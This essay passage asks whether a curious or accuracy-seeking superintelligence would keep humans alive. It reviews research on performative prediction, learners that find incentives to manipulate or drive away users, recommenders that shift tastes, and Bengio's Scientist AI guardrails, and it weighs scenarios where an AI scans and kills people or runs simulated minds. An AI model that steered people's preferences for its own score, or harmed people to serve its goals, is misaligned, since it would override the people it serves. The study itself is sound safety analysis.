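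The physicist and neuroscientist Karl Friston, a leading defender of this kind of theory, replies that a dark room is surprising to a human, because humans don't expect to spend their lives in one. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes H[S], which measures how unpredictable an agent's states are in general, from H[S|m], which measures how surprising they are given the agent's model *m*. That model can include innate expectations, such as not being dehydrated. A dehydrated person can then reduce the prediction error by finding water.

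Sun and Firestone worry that if people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave, anything else they do can be explained the same way. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark try to explain where such persistent predictions come from. They say that some predictions about the body are innate, while others become firm through habit or learning from parents and friends. This gives the theory more content, at least for animals that evolved and grew up in families.

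An AI that wanted few errors could put humans in the dark room and stay outside, so hunger and boredom wouldn't help them. Its wish to improve its predictions would protect them only until it had little left to learn. Friston's reply is more promising, because an AI that firmly expected a world full of free and busy people would be surprised to find them gone and might act to keep them. But somebody would have to give it that expectation, and the AI could remove the mismatch by revising the expectation instead. Sun and Firestone raise the same difficulty about thirst, since it may be easier to stop predicting that you will drink than to find water. Developers could perhaps make the expectation impossible to revise, but then the AI would have a reason to hold people to it. For example, an AI that couldn't stop expecting everyone to marry at 25 would have a reason to pressure them to do so.

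### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor can also change people without locking anybody up, because people act on its predictions. If a bank predicts that a customer will probably default and charges her a high interest rate for that reason, the high rate makes her more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the name "performative" to predictions that influence their own targets, and defined the error of a model in these conditions as

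PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, ℓ measures its error in a case Z, and D(θ) is the mix of cases that arises once people act on the model's predictions. Changing θ therefore changes both the predictions and the people.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same mathematics applies to a marathon runner whose coach announces her chance of finishing. Suppose her real chance is 70% if he announces 50%, and it rises by two percentage points for every ten he adds to his forecast.

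| The coach announces | Her real chance of finishing | The coach's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

A coach who keeps updating his forecast will see that she finishes 74% of the time and announce 74%, which raises her chance to 74.8%, and so on until he settles at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call this forecast "performatively stable" because it is still accurate after she has responded to it. But a coach who wanted to minimise his errors, and knew how his forecasts affected her, would lie and announce 83.3%. Exaggerating adds a little to his error, but it also makes her more likely to finish, and the more predictable result reduces his error by more.

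Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's review of the field, *Performative Prediction* (2023), calls the two ways of reducing error "learning" and "steering". Ordinary retraining only does the first. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable forecast if the error measure is well behaved and a small change in the model has only a small effect on people. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to any online algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero, which roughly means that in the long run it does as well as the best fixed model would have done on the same data. A system that only corrects its past mistakes will therefore tend towards a forecast of 75% rather than the exaggerated 83.3%.

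This is somewhat reassuring, but stability doesn't guarantee a good result. In an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), retraining settles on the model with the largest performative error. We also can't tell from a predictor's record whether it has left people alone. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape what happens even when no practical test can distinguish its predictions from the true outcomes. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), performative effects occur whenever a model's predictions concern people, so a system that has no preference about outcomes can still affect them.

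### Do learning systems discover that they can change people?

The coach knew how his forecasts would affect the runner. A learning system might learn to exploit such an effect without anyone telling it about the effect. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with programs that were tiny by today's standards. In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would stop varying in the next round. The program could therefore make its later task easier by making a worse guess now.

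Programs that learned in the ordinary way, by adjusting after each error, almost never did this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often started making the worse guess, even though the definition of a good prediction hadn't changed. Learners that happened to guess high had easier tasks later, so they scored well and the training copied them.

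The effect can also arise without this kind of selection. In another test, a program played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the present round and raised it by a whole point in the next. The developers had set it to maximize only its present score, so it should never have cooperated. Yet when trained with a common method called Q-learning, with no population, it cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three runs out of five. The program usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the point from having cooperated the round before. This led it to overestimate the value of cooperating.

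The experiment closest to this question used a simulated news site, where a small neural network predicted which articles users would click. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Such a site can raise its accuracy by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. With population-based training, the network became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left.

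Krueger and colleagues built these effects into the simulation, so it doesn't show how often real systems have them. It does show that a training method can increase the effects without any change in the goal. Population-based training produced more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that a system has to be fairly good at predicting people before it can gain by changing them. This makes the result more worrying for a very capable AI. The simulated users only stopped visiting the site, but the system's accuracy would have been the same if they had died.

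Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that if one learner manipulated its users, another would get the benefit. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed on the news site.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that tries to keep people engaged. They simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle and could move along it. They made users with certain tastes choose less randomly than others, so a recommender could match what those users wanted more reliably and engage them more. They then compared a recommender that considered only the next choice with one that planned ahead, and scored the results by users' tastes at the time and by the tastes those users started with.

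| Recommender | Engagement by current tastes | Engagement by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the highest engagement by moving nearly everyone's tastes to the same part of the circle. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement somewhat. Carroll and colleagues admit that they chose a setting in which a recommender would gain by manipulating people, and that real preferences are more complicated. But the result fits the agent that earns a point for every right guess. A recommender gets no engagement if its users die, so it has a reason to keep them alive, but it has no reason to preserve their original tastes.

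### A predictor with no stake in the answer

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a predictor that, unlike all these systems, has no way to benefit from changing people. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), he launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, to develop a safer alternative to today's leading models. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call their design "Scientist AI". It would form theories that explain its data and use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true, without pursuing goals in the world.

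They accept that an AI that wanted long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. Their main defence is to train the system on a fixed set of data that it can't change, so that during training it can lower its error only by changing its own parameters. They also want it to keep no memory from one question to the next, so that it can't pursue a plan across many answers.

Fixed data don't solve every problem. Suppose someone asks a system whether a bank will collapse next week, and everybody will hear the answer. If the system predicts a collapse, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank collapses. If it predicts that the bank will survive, nobody panics and the bank survives. Both answers would be accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking instead what would happen if nobody heard the answer. That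 question has one right answer, though that answer may be wrong about what happens when people do hear it. If the imagined situation contradicts what the system has learned, the probability may be undefined, and they would have the system reject such questions.

Training on fixed data doesn't reward a system for influencing the world, but that may not determine what the system values. *Partial Agency*, a post about AIs that pursue only some of the ways to improve their score, points out that a system could give short-sighted answers throughout training while having less short-sighted values.

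Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) answer this question with a theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their system treats most of what people write as evidence that somebody claimed it, so that it explains human goals without adopting them. Their central requirement, "consequence-invariance", is that the effects of using a prediction never influence the training. A guardrail also withholds an answer if the predicted risk of harm is too high. To get past it, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are very rare among all the possible ones and that nothing in the training favours them. If they are right and some further assumptions hold, the training is very unlikely to produce one.

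This is a good answer to the worry that a predictor will acquire a secret goal for no particular reason, but it is less certain that developers would meet the conditions. The 2026 paper lists what the step that sorts claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't give a finished method. It also forbids developers to choose future predictors by the outcomes of people using earlier ones. A company that tries twenty predictors for a year and keeps the one with the best record breaks this rule. It is manually making the same kind of selection that population-based training made with Krueger's news site. Most companies would find the rule hard to follow, because they would have to ignore which of their products had worked best.

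The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes or the misuse of accurate predictions, and someone could still build the predictor into an agent with its own goals. *AI Safety* (2026) so treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. Bengio and colleagues had already seen a need for such controls in 2025, when they proposed using the predictor to design experiments. The predictor would favour experiments with the highest expected information gain, and they wanted the guardrail to screen out any that were dangerous or unethical.

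A Scientist AI that worked as intended would have no reason of its own to preserve humans. If the evidence pointed to no humans being alive in a thousand years, it would predict that as readily as it would predict ten billion. The guardrail might still save them if the people who set it up had counted human extinction as a harm.

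## Could a simulation replace living humans?

An agent that wants to study or predict people needs them only as a source of evidence, and a good simulation might supply the same evidence. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everybody and then vaporise the originals as "unnecessary and inconvenient". It would use the scans to run many rough simulations, and perhaps a few detailed ones, to learn the general principles of intelligent life. Then it would simulate a trillion other intelligent creatures, lose interest in the subject, and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

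Alexander compares the rough simulations to the computer game SimCity, whose citizens are little more than preferences about traffic. An agent can use a crude simulation to predict where jams will form, without modeling the drivers' dreams, and save detailed simulations for questions that need them.

To carry out this plan, the agent needs enough data to build the simulations, enough computing power to run them, and a way to check that they behave as people would. Computing power is probably the easiest of these to get.

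### How much computing power would it take?

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, estimated what it would take to simulate every thought and experience that humans have ever had. He assumed that 100 billion people had lived for 50 years each:

100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds a year = 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human life

He estimated that one brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The low figure is scaled up from a piece of the retina whose function engineers have reproduced, and the high one comes from the number of synapses and how often they fire. He gave the total as roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, but his own figures multiply to about 10³⁴ to 10³⁷, so his total is some fifteen times too low. The error hardly affects his argument, because he compares the total with a computer as massive as a large planet, which could perform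 about 10⁴² operations a second. That computer would need only 15 millionths of a second even for the corrected total.

If 10¹⁷ operations per second can simulate a brain in enough detail, the computers needed to simulate all eight billion people alive today could fit into a cubic metre, not counting their cooling and power supply. Bostrom cites a design by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10²¹ instructions per second. Each cube could run 10,000 people at normal speed, so simulating everyone would take 800,000 cubes. By comparison, Turchin's space stations would need 10 tons of material for each living person.

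The computing needed depends enormously on how much of the brain's detail the simulation has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom's report *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) estimates it for several levels of detail. The last column of the table applies these estimates to the same planet-sized computer.

| What the simulation includes | Operations a second for one brain | Time to run all human mental history |
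|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's high estimate of 2003 | 10¹⁷ | 15 millionths of a second |
| The firing of each neuron | 10¹⁸ | 150 millionths of a second |
| Electrical activity inside each neuron | 10²² | 1.5 seconds |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | About 50 trillion years |

The agent probably wouldn't need to simulate individual molecules. Bostrom argues that the brain must have a lot of redundancy at small scales, because its parts are noisy and unreliable. For example, people with a mild fever can still recognise their relatives, even though the molecules in their brains are moving faster.

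But Bostrom's estimate leaves out nearly everything around the brains. He suggests that the simulator could fill in microscopic details only when somebody looks at them, and edit the memory of anyone who noticed a mistake. The simulated people would then never find anything wrong, but an agent studying them could still be misled. Suppose a simulated biologist looks at a new virus through a microscope. If the simulator makes up what she sees, the panic or vaccine that follows is partly made up too. Bostrom also thinks the simulator would have to represent computers in full, and that they might eventually take more computation to simulate than the brains. An agent that wanted to know how humans live beside a superintelligence would have to simulate the superintelligence too.

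A good simulation would teach the agent more about the causes of historical events than real history could. Real history happens only once, so historians may never settle whether a bad harvest caused a revolution. In a simulation, the agent could run the same decade a thousand times with a bad harvest and a thousand times with a good one.

Bostrom also mentions that such simulations might have negligible scientific value to a civilisation much more intelligent than ours. The agent would then have no reason to run them. But if it could learn nothing from a rerun of all human history, it could probably learn very little from living humans either.

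### How well can AI simulate people now?

Today's simulations of people are language models that imitate what a person would say or choose. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on topics from their childhoods to their views on policing. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. A language model then read what each person had said and answered other questions as that person. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often different methods matched the person's own answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

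| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, sex, race and so on | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers as well | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

People match their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so that is a reasonable target for a simulation. Claude's best simulation reaches 92% of that target, but always giving the most common answer reaches 75% of it. It seems fairer to use 75% as the starting point, in which case the simulation covers about two thirds of the remaining distance to the target.

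The simulation did worse at predicting choices about money in games where participants decided, for example, how much to give to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everybody. Participants' own choices differed from their earlier ones by only 0.21. The interviews contained a lot of information about what people believe but apparently very little about what they do when generosity costs them money.

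*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) tested "digital twins", simulations each built from one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins completed the same 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article. The twins' answers were 74.8% accurate, on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses. Twins given only basic facts such as age and income scored 74.6%, and a model given no information about the person scored 73.4%. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence. The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

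AI is better at predicting groups. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to play representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and it did at least as well as human forecasters. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the correlations were low for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups. Still, Alexander's AI wants this sort of knowledge from its rough simulations. It is looking for general principles, so it wouldn't matter much if each simulated person differed from the original.

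It would matter if the simulations had to stand in for missing people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested this directly. Suppose researchers need 1,000 people for a study and can find only 900. Can digital twins of other people make up for the missing hundred? In 12 experiments at their original sizes, they never could. The most that twins can contribute is

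largest possible saving = ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between how far each person differs from the group average and how far the twin does. The highest ρ in the 12 experiments was 0.26, which would save at most 6.7% of the people. In an experiment on framing, where the wording of a choice affects what people choose, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well, at 0.94 standard deviations against 0.76 for humans. But ρ was 0.003, so the twins contained essentially no information about *which* people would differ from the average. Newer models and an easier topic, what Democrats and Republicans think of each other, raised the best saving only to 6.9%.

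People's reactions to new situations are especially hard to simulate. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) reports a test by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, who interviewed 54 people about subjects such as healthcare and public surveillance. The best models correctly inferred 77.6% of people's current beliefs, but only 68.6% of their answers about new situations. The participants gave the same answers two weeks later 85.7% of the time. Longer interviews didn't reliably help, and one model got worse with them. When GPT-4o judged that somebody would change their mind about healthcare, it usually got the direction right, but it was right only 49% of the time about whether they would change it at all.

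Friends also notice what a simulation gets wrong. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an experiment in imitating a volunteer from ten years of their private messages. The imitations did far better with strangers than with people who knew the volunteer.

More human data can improve the simulations. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) introduced Chiron, a language model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and artificial respondents whose answers match the published results of experiments. It predicted individuals' answers correctly 50% of the time across 29 kinds of behaviour, compared with 39% to 42% for leading general models. In experiments it hadn't seen, its estimates of effect sizes were off by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 to 3.9 for the general models. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior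 Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues) also improved predictions of new studies by training models on 2.9 million answers from real people. Much of the weakness of ordinary language models may therefore come from their training as helpful assistants, which don't answer as most people would.

Making many simulated people is already easy. Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026) reports that a project led from Harvard and MIT has built 8.3 billion AI personas, roughly one for every living human. It also reports that the field still has no agreed way to check how accurate such simulations are.

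We can't infer much from these results about what a superintelligence could do, because the simulations fail due to how people build them today, and they are improving. But the tests do show that a simulation can get the averages right while capturing almost nothing about individuals, so an agent could easily overestimate how good its copies are.

### What happens when the simulation runs by itself?

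In most of these tests, a model predicts one answer at a time from things a real person has said or done. If no living humans were left, the simulated people would have to react to their own earlier behavior, and small mistakes could build up.

The best-known case is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made it by training the language model Llama on more than ten million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They left a tenth of the participants out of the training data, then used Centaur to predict each of those participants' choices from their earlier ones. It typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for psychologists' specialised models, and it beat those models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well when the experiments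 were changed, for example when a treasure hunt by spaceship became one by magic carpet.

A model can predict people's choices well and still not behave like them, as *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) explains. For example, a game might have two slot machines, one that pays out 80% of the time and one that pays out 20%, with the odds swapping halfway through. A program that always predicts that the player will repeat their last choice will be right on most turns, because players rarely switch. But if the program plays the game itself, it will never switch, even after its machine becomes the worse one. Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices well, but when it played by itself it adjusted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all.

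The two teams disagree about another slot-machine game. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing by itself, won about as much as people do and explored in a similar way. People typically explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not. So a simulation can match people on the statistics its makers check and differ from them on others.

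A cruder simulation is sometimes just as good. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a system in which a language model writes short programs to predict people's choices. The programs did at least as well as Centaur. This supports Alexander's guess that an agent could learn a lot from simple models, at least about simple behaviour, such as choosing between two slot machines.

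An agent could avoid relying on imitation by copying the brain itself. The copy would contain whatever makes a person change her mind, even if nobody understood what that was. So far, scientists have worked on much smaller brains. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped the connections among the roughly 140,000 neurons of a fruit fly. Shiu and colleagues then used the map to build a simplified simulation of the whole brain. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that make a fly stick out its mouthparts to feed. But a wiring diagram leaves out some of what affects a neuron's behavior, including some of the chemicals that act on it. A human brain is also much larger, with about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

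### How would the agent check its simulations?

Peng and colleagues found out what was wrong with their digital twins by asking the twins and the humans the same new questions. An agent that had killed everyone couldn't do this. It could hold back some of its records when building the simulations and then test the simulations against them, but those records would cover only situations that people had already been in.

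People tend to stick with whatever option they get if they do nothing, which psychologists call the default effect. Peng and colleagues found that the twins showed this effect strongly in a famous old experiment but not in a new one the researchers designed. The old experiment was presumably in the models' training data. An agent that tested its simulations against its library could be misled in the same way, because the simulations might pass by repeating results they were trained on.

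A curious agent has a good reason not to kill people as soon as it has scanned them, because it should first test its simulation by predicting the results of new experiments on living people and then running them. But this reason gets weaker with each successful prediction, and the tests don't need the whole population. An agent that copied brains in detail could also check the copies by comparing each simulated neuron with a real one in a dish.

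### Is the original ever the best model?

The physicist Stephen Wolfram gives a more ambitious reason to keep the original. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he calls a process "computationally irreducible" if there is no quicker way to find out what it will do than to go through its steps. The orbit of Mars is reducible, because an astronomer can calculate where Mars will be in a thousand years without calculating its position on every day until then. Wolfram's favourite example of an irreducible process is a row of black and white cells. A simple rule colours each cell in the next row according to the three cells above it, and the pattern looks so disorderly that he thinks finding the millionth row requires working out the rows before it. If human history is irreducible too, an agent can't use a formula to predict what people will be doing in 2500.

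But a simulation, unlike a formula of that kind, also goes through the steps, only on different hardware and much faster. A laptop can produce in a moment a pattern that would take someone with a pencil a lifetime, but it can't skip steps either. So Wolfram's argument, if it applies to people, counts against Alexander's crude simulations, because leaving out steps could change the result, but not against detailed ones.

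If the agent needed to know what every molecule was doing, it might do best to keep the original human. The planet-sized computer would need ten seconds to simulate one second of one brain at that level of detail. The brain itself does this in one second, weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses less power than most incandescent bulbs, so no exact model of a person would be more efficient than the person. But it is hard to think of a question about human nature that requires this much detail, because most of what the molecules do is noise that would be different if the same person lived through the same day again.

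An agent would need living humans only if it wanted to know what will really happen to humanity. Small accidents can have large effects on history. If the phone rings at the wrong moment, a couple conceives a different child or none. A simulation that got the timing of one such call wrong would soon contain people who never existed in reality, and after a few centuries almost everyone in it would be such a person. The agent could use simulations to study many possible futures, but not to find out which one will actually happen.

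When Musk says that a curious AI will want to know where humanity will go, he may mean humanity's actual future. This is probably his best reply to Alexander, if he does mean it, because a simulation can't replace the people who will live that future. But most scientists would rather run an experiment a thousand times than once, and simulations would allow that. The reply therefore works only if the agent cares which future is the real one. Even then, an agent that cared only about knowing what happens to humanity could make the answer very simple by killing everybody.

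### Do models go bad without fresh data?

Another argument for keeping humans is that AI models can lose information about the original data when they learn from each other. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained several generations of language models on text that earlier models had written. The models gradually lost the less common things in the original data and ended up with a distorted picture of it, which the researchers call "model collapse".

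Rare things disappear first because a sample can easily miss them. Suppose one person in a thousand plays the harp, and each new model learns from 1,000 people simulated by the last one. The chance that none of the thousand is a harpist is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If that happens, neither the next model nor any model after it can learn that anyone plays the harp. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns of a similar problem within a single simulation, where AI characters that interact for a long time may come to behave alike.

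A commentator could easily conclude that an AI will always need living people to supply it with fresh data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, show why this doesn't follow. Shumailov and colleagues' models mostly threw away the old data in each generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added the new synthetic data to it, and the models didn't collapse. They also proved this for linear regression, a simple statistical method. If *v* is the error of the first model, then after *n* generations the error is

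with the old data replaced: n × v

with all data kept: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × v

The first error grows without limit. The second never exceeds about 1.64*v*, even after a billion generations.

Dohmatob and colleagues' *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports a less encouraging result. If even a small part of the training data is synthetic, adding more data may eventually stop improving the model. The obvious solution is to label the synthetic data and keep it separate from the real data, which would be easy for an agent that had made all the synthetic data itself.

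So model collapse gives the agent a reason to keep its original data about humans, and perhaps to collect much more before doing anything drastic, but no reason to keep the humans themselves. Data about a living population go out of date as people invent new slang and religions, but this stops once there is no one left to change.

### Would the simulated people be people?

If the simulations were themselves people, the agent would not have got rid of humanity altogether. Bostrom assumes "substrate-independence", the view that a mind doesn't have to run on a biological brain. He needs only a modest version, in which a computer would have experiences if it copied the structure of the brain's computations in enough detail, perhaps down to single synapses. A computer that merely behaved like a person might still feel nothing. He says this version is quite widely accepted, though not entirely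 uncontroversial.

The philosopher John Searle objected to ideas like this by pointing out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. But a simulated calculator that adds 2 and 2 really does get 4. Whether a simulated headache hurts depends on whether pain is more like rain or more like addition, and there is no agreed way to find out.

If Bostrom is right, the more questions about humans a simulation can answer, the more of the human it has to copy, and the more likely it is to be a person. A SimCity citizen is surely not a person, but it can replace a human only for a few simple questions. An agent that needed a perfect substitute for eight billion humans might have to create eight billion people. Bostrom also considers "shadow-people", whom the simulator makes just convincing enough that the fully simulated people don't notice. But he doubts that they would need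 much less computing power, and says it isn't obvious that something could behave exactly like a human without being conscious.

The plan would still harm the people the agent scans. If somebody made a perfect copy of you while you slept, you would still object to being killed afterward. The copy might be a person with all your memories, and might even think it was you, but killing you would leave only one of the two alive. Some philosophers think that surviving as a copy is as good as ordinary survival. Even if they are right, the copies would live only as long as the agent had a use for them, and unlike scans that stay in storage, they could suffer.

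In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such minds "mind crime". He imagines an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to improve its understanding of human psychology, exposes them to various stimuli, and destroys them when it has nothing more to learn from them, as scientists do with laboratory rats. If simulating each brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, his planet-sized computer could run 10²⁵ people at once, about a hundred trillion for every human who has ever lived. For anyone who hopes that curiosity will make an AI good for humans, this mistreatment is probably a greater concern than extinction, because an AI that wanted to know how people react to torture could run the experiment as many times as it liked.

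Alexander doesn't know whether the simulated people would be conscious, and adds that the AI wouldn't care. Its developers might care, and they could try to forbid it to run simulations detailed enough to be people. If they succeeded, the AI would have to study real people to answer any question that a crude simulation couldn't. That would give it some reason to keep them alive, but the rule wouldn't stop it from subjecting them to the experiments it would otherwise have run on simulations.

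## Could a small sample or an archive replace the population?

A pollster can predict how a country will vote by asking a few thousand people, and a historian can study the Romans from the writings and objects they left behind. Similarly, an agent that didn't trust its simulations might keep only a small group of living humans, or a good archive and no humans. Either would take far fewer resources than keeping everybody.

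### How many people would it need?

Suppose the agent wants to know what proportion of humans are afraid of heights. If it picks *n* people at random and tests them, its typical error is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where *p* is the true proportion. The error is largest when *p* is one half, so the table uses that.

| People tested | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5 percentage points |
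| 10,000 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 percentage points |
| 8 billion | 0.0006 percentage points |

The last row applies only if the agent treats everyone alive as a sample of all possible people, since testing everyone alive would show exactly how many of them fear heights. Expanding the sample from 10,000 people to 8 billion makes it 800,000 times larger and removes an error of half a percentage point. A theory of human nature is unlikely to depend on whether 31.2% or 31.7% of people fear heights.

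A sample that is good for estimating averages can be useless for studying anything rare. If one person in a million has some trait, there is a 99% chance that a random group of 10,000 includes nobody with it. The agent would need about three million random people to be 95% sure of including one. A random 10,000 would also include no speakers of most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

But the agent doesn't have to choose at random, because it can examine all eight billion people and keep a few of the about 8,000 who have the trait. This works for any trait it knows how to recognise. Making the trait last is harder. Suppose one member of the group carries a rare gene, people have two children on average, and each of the carrier's children has an even chance of inheriting it. If family sizes vary at random, there is a 37% chance that no child inherits the gene and it disappears in a single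 generation. The agent would have to decide who has children with whom, or store the gene somewhere other than in people.

### One civilisation

Some of what an agent might want to study exists only in large groups. About 10,000 people can run a state, as they do in Tuvalu, which has a parliament and a seat at the United Nations. But Tuvalu uses Australian dollars and imports its fuel. Nobody could learn from 10,000 isolated people how a currency crisis spreads between continents, or how pilots everywhere come to speak the same language. To study these things, an agent would have to keep many more people, though perhaps not everyone. If a hundred million were enough for a working world economy, the agent would still have no use for nearly 99% of the population.

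Even eight billion people are a poor sample for questions of this kind, because they all belong to one civilisation. Survey statisticians have a formula for what a sample is worth when its members resemble each other because they come from the same place:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Across all the civilisations that could have arisen, some share ρ of the differences between people comes from which civilisation they belong to. If ρ is 0.1, 100 people from one civilisation count as about 9.2 independent cases, 10,000 as about 9.99, and eight billion as just under 10. For a fact about the civilisation itself, such as whether it invented money, ρ is 1, so any number of people counts as one case.

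History adds a few more cases. People in the Americas and Eurasia developed farming, cities and writing separately, so for some questions there are at least two cases to compare. But the evidence is in the ground and in museums, so the agent could study it without keeping anyone alive.

An agent that wanted more societies to study could divide the population into 800,000 groups of 10,000, put each in its own space station, and stop them from communicating. At first the groups would share religions, jokes and memories of the same wars, but after some centuries they might differ enough to count as separate societies. This is one of the few plans for which eight billion people are much more useful than ten thousand. However, it would destroy the existing civilisation even though it kept the population, and an agent with good simulations could get the same variety with fewer resources.

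### Which people would it keep?

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out a way to choose which members of a collection to save. In *On Diversity* (1992) he derived a measure of how diverse a collection is, and in *What to Preserve?* (1993) he applied it to the world's fifteen species of crane. He left out beauty and usefulness, which one can add later, and counted only how different the members are from each other. His measure is

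V(S) = max over i of [ V(S without i) + d(i, S without i) ]

Here V(S) is the diversity of the collection S, and d is the distance from member *i* to its closest relative among the others. So the collection loses a lot of diversity when a member with no close relatives disappears, and none when an identical member remains.

Suppose a group consists of two identical twins and a stranger. One person alone has a diversity of 100 units, the stranger is 50 units from each twin, and the twins are 1 unit apart because they have led slightly different lives. The three together have a diversity of 100 + 50 + 1 = 151. Removing one twin lowers this to 150, while removing the stranger lowers it to 101. An agent with room for two should therefore keep the stranger and either twin.

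Weitzman measured the distance between crane species by differences in their DNA. He then calculated, for each species, how much expected diversity would rise if that species became slightly less likely to die out in the wild, and scaled the fifteen results to add up to 100.

| Crane | Chance of extinction in 50 years | Distance to closest relative | Gain from making it safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey crowned | 6% | 86 | 14.1 |
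| Sandhill | 1% | 114 | 11.1 |
| Black crowned | 19% | 86 | 8.7 |
| Whooping | 35% | 29 | 4.5 |
| Eurasian | 2% | 7 | 1.3 |

The wild flock had only about 150 whooping cranes, but the species has several close relatives, so its extinction would reduce the crane family's diversity only a little. The sandhill crane has no close relative, so it ranks far above the whooping crane even though it is the safest species in the family.

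As a species, humans are in the same position as the sandhill crane. Their closest living relatives are chimpanzees and bonobos, whose ancestors separated from theirs several million years ago. An agent that valued diversity in Weitzman's sense would have quite a good reason to keep some humans, at least until it had made something similar. It would have much less reason to keep a particular person who has a close living relative, such as a brother.

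Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, added a budget. Noah can't fit every species into the Ark, and boarding only improves a species' chances. Weitzman's rule gives each species a score:

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is how distinctive the species is, U is its other value, ΔP is how much boarding raises its chance of survival, and C is how much of the budget boarding uses. Noah boards the species with the highest scores until the Ark is full.

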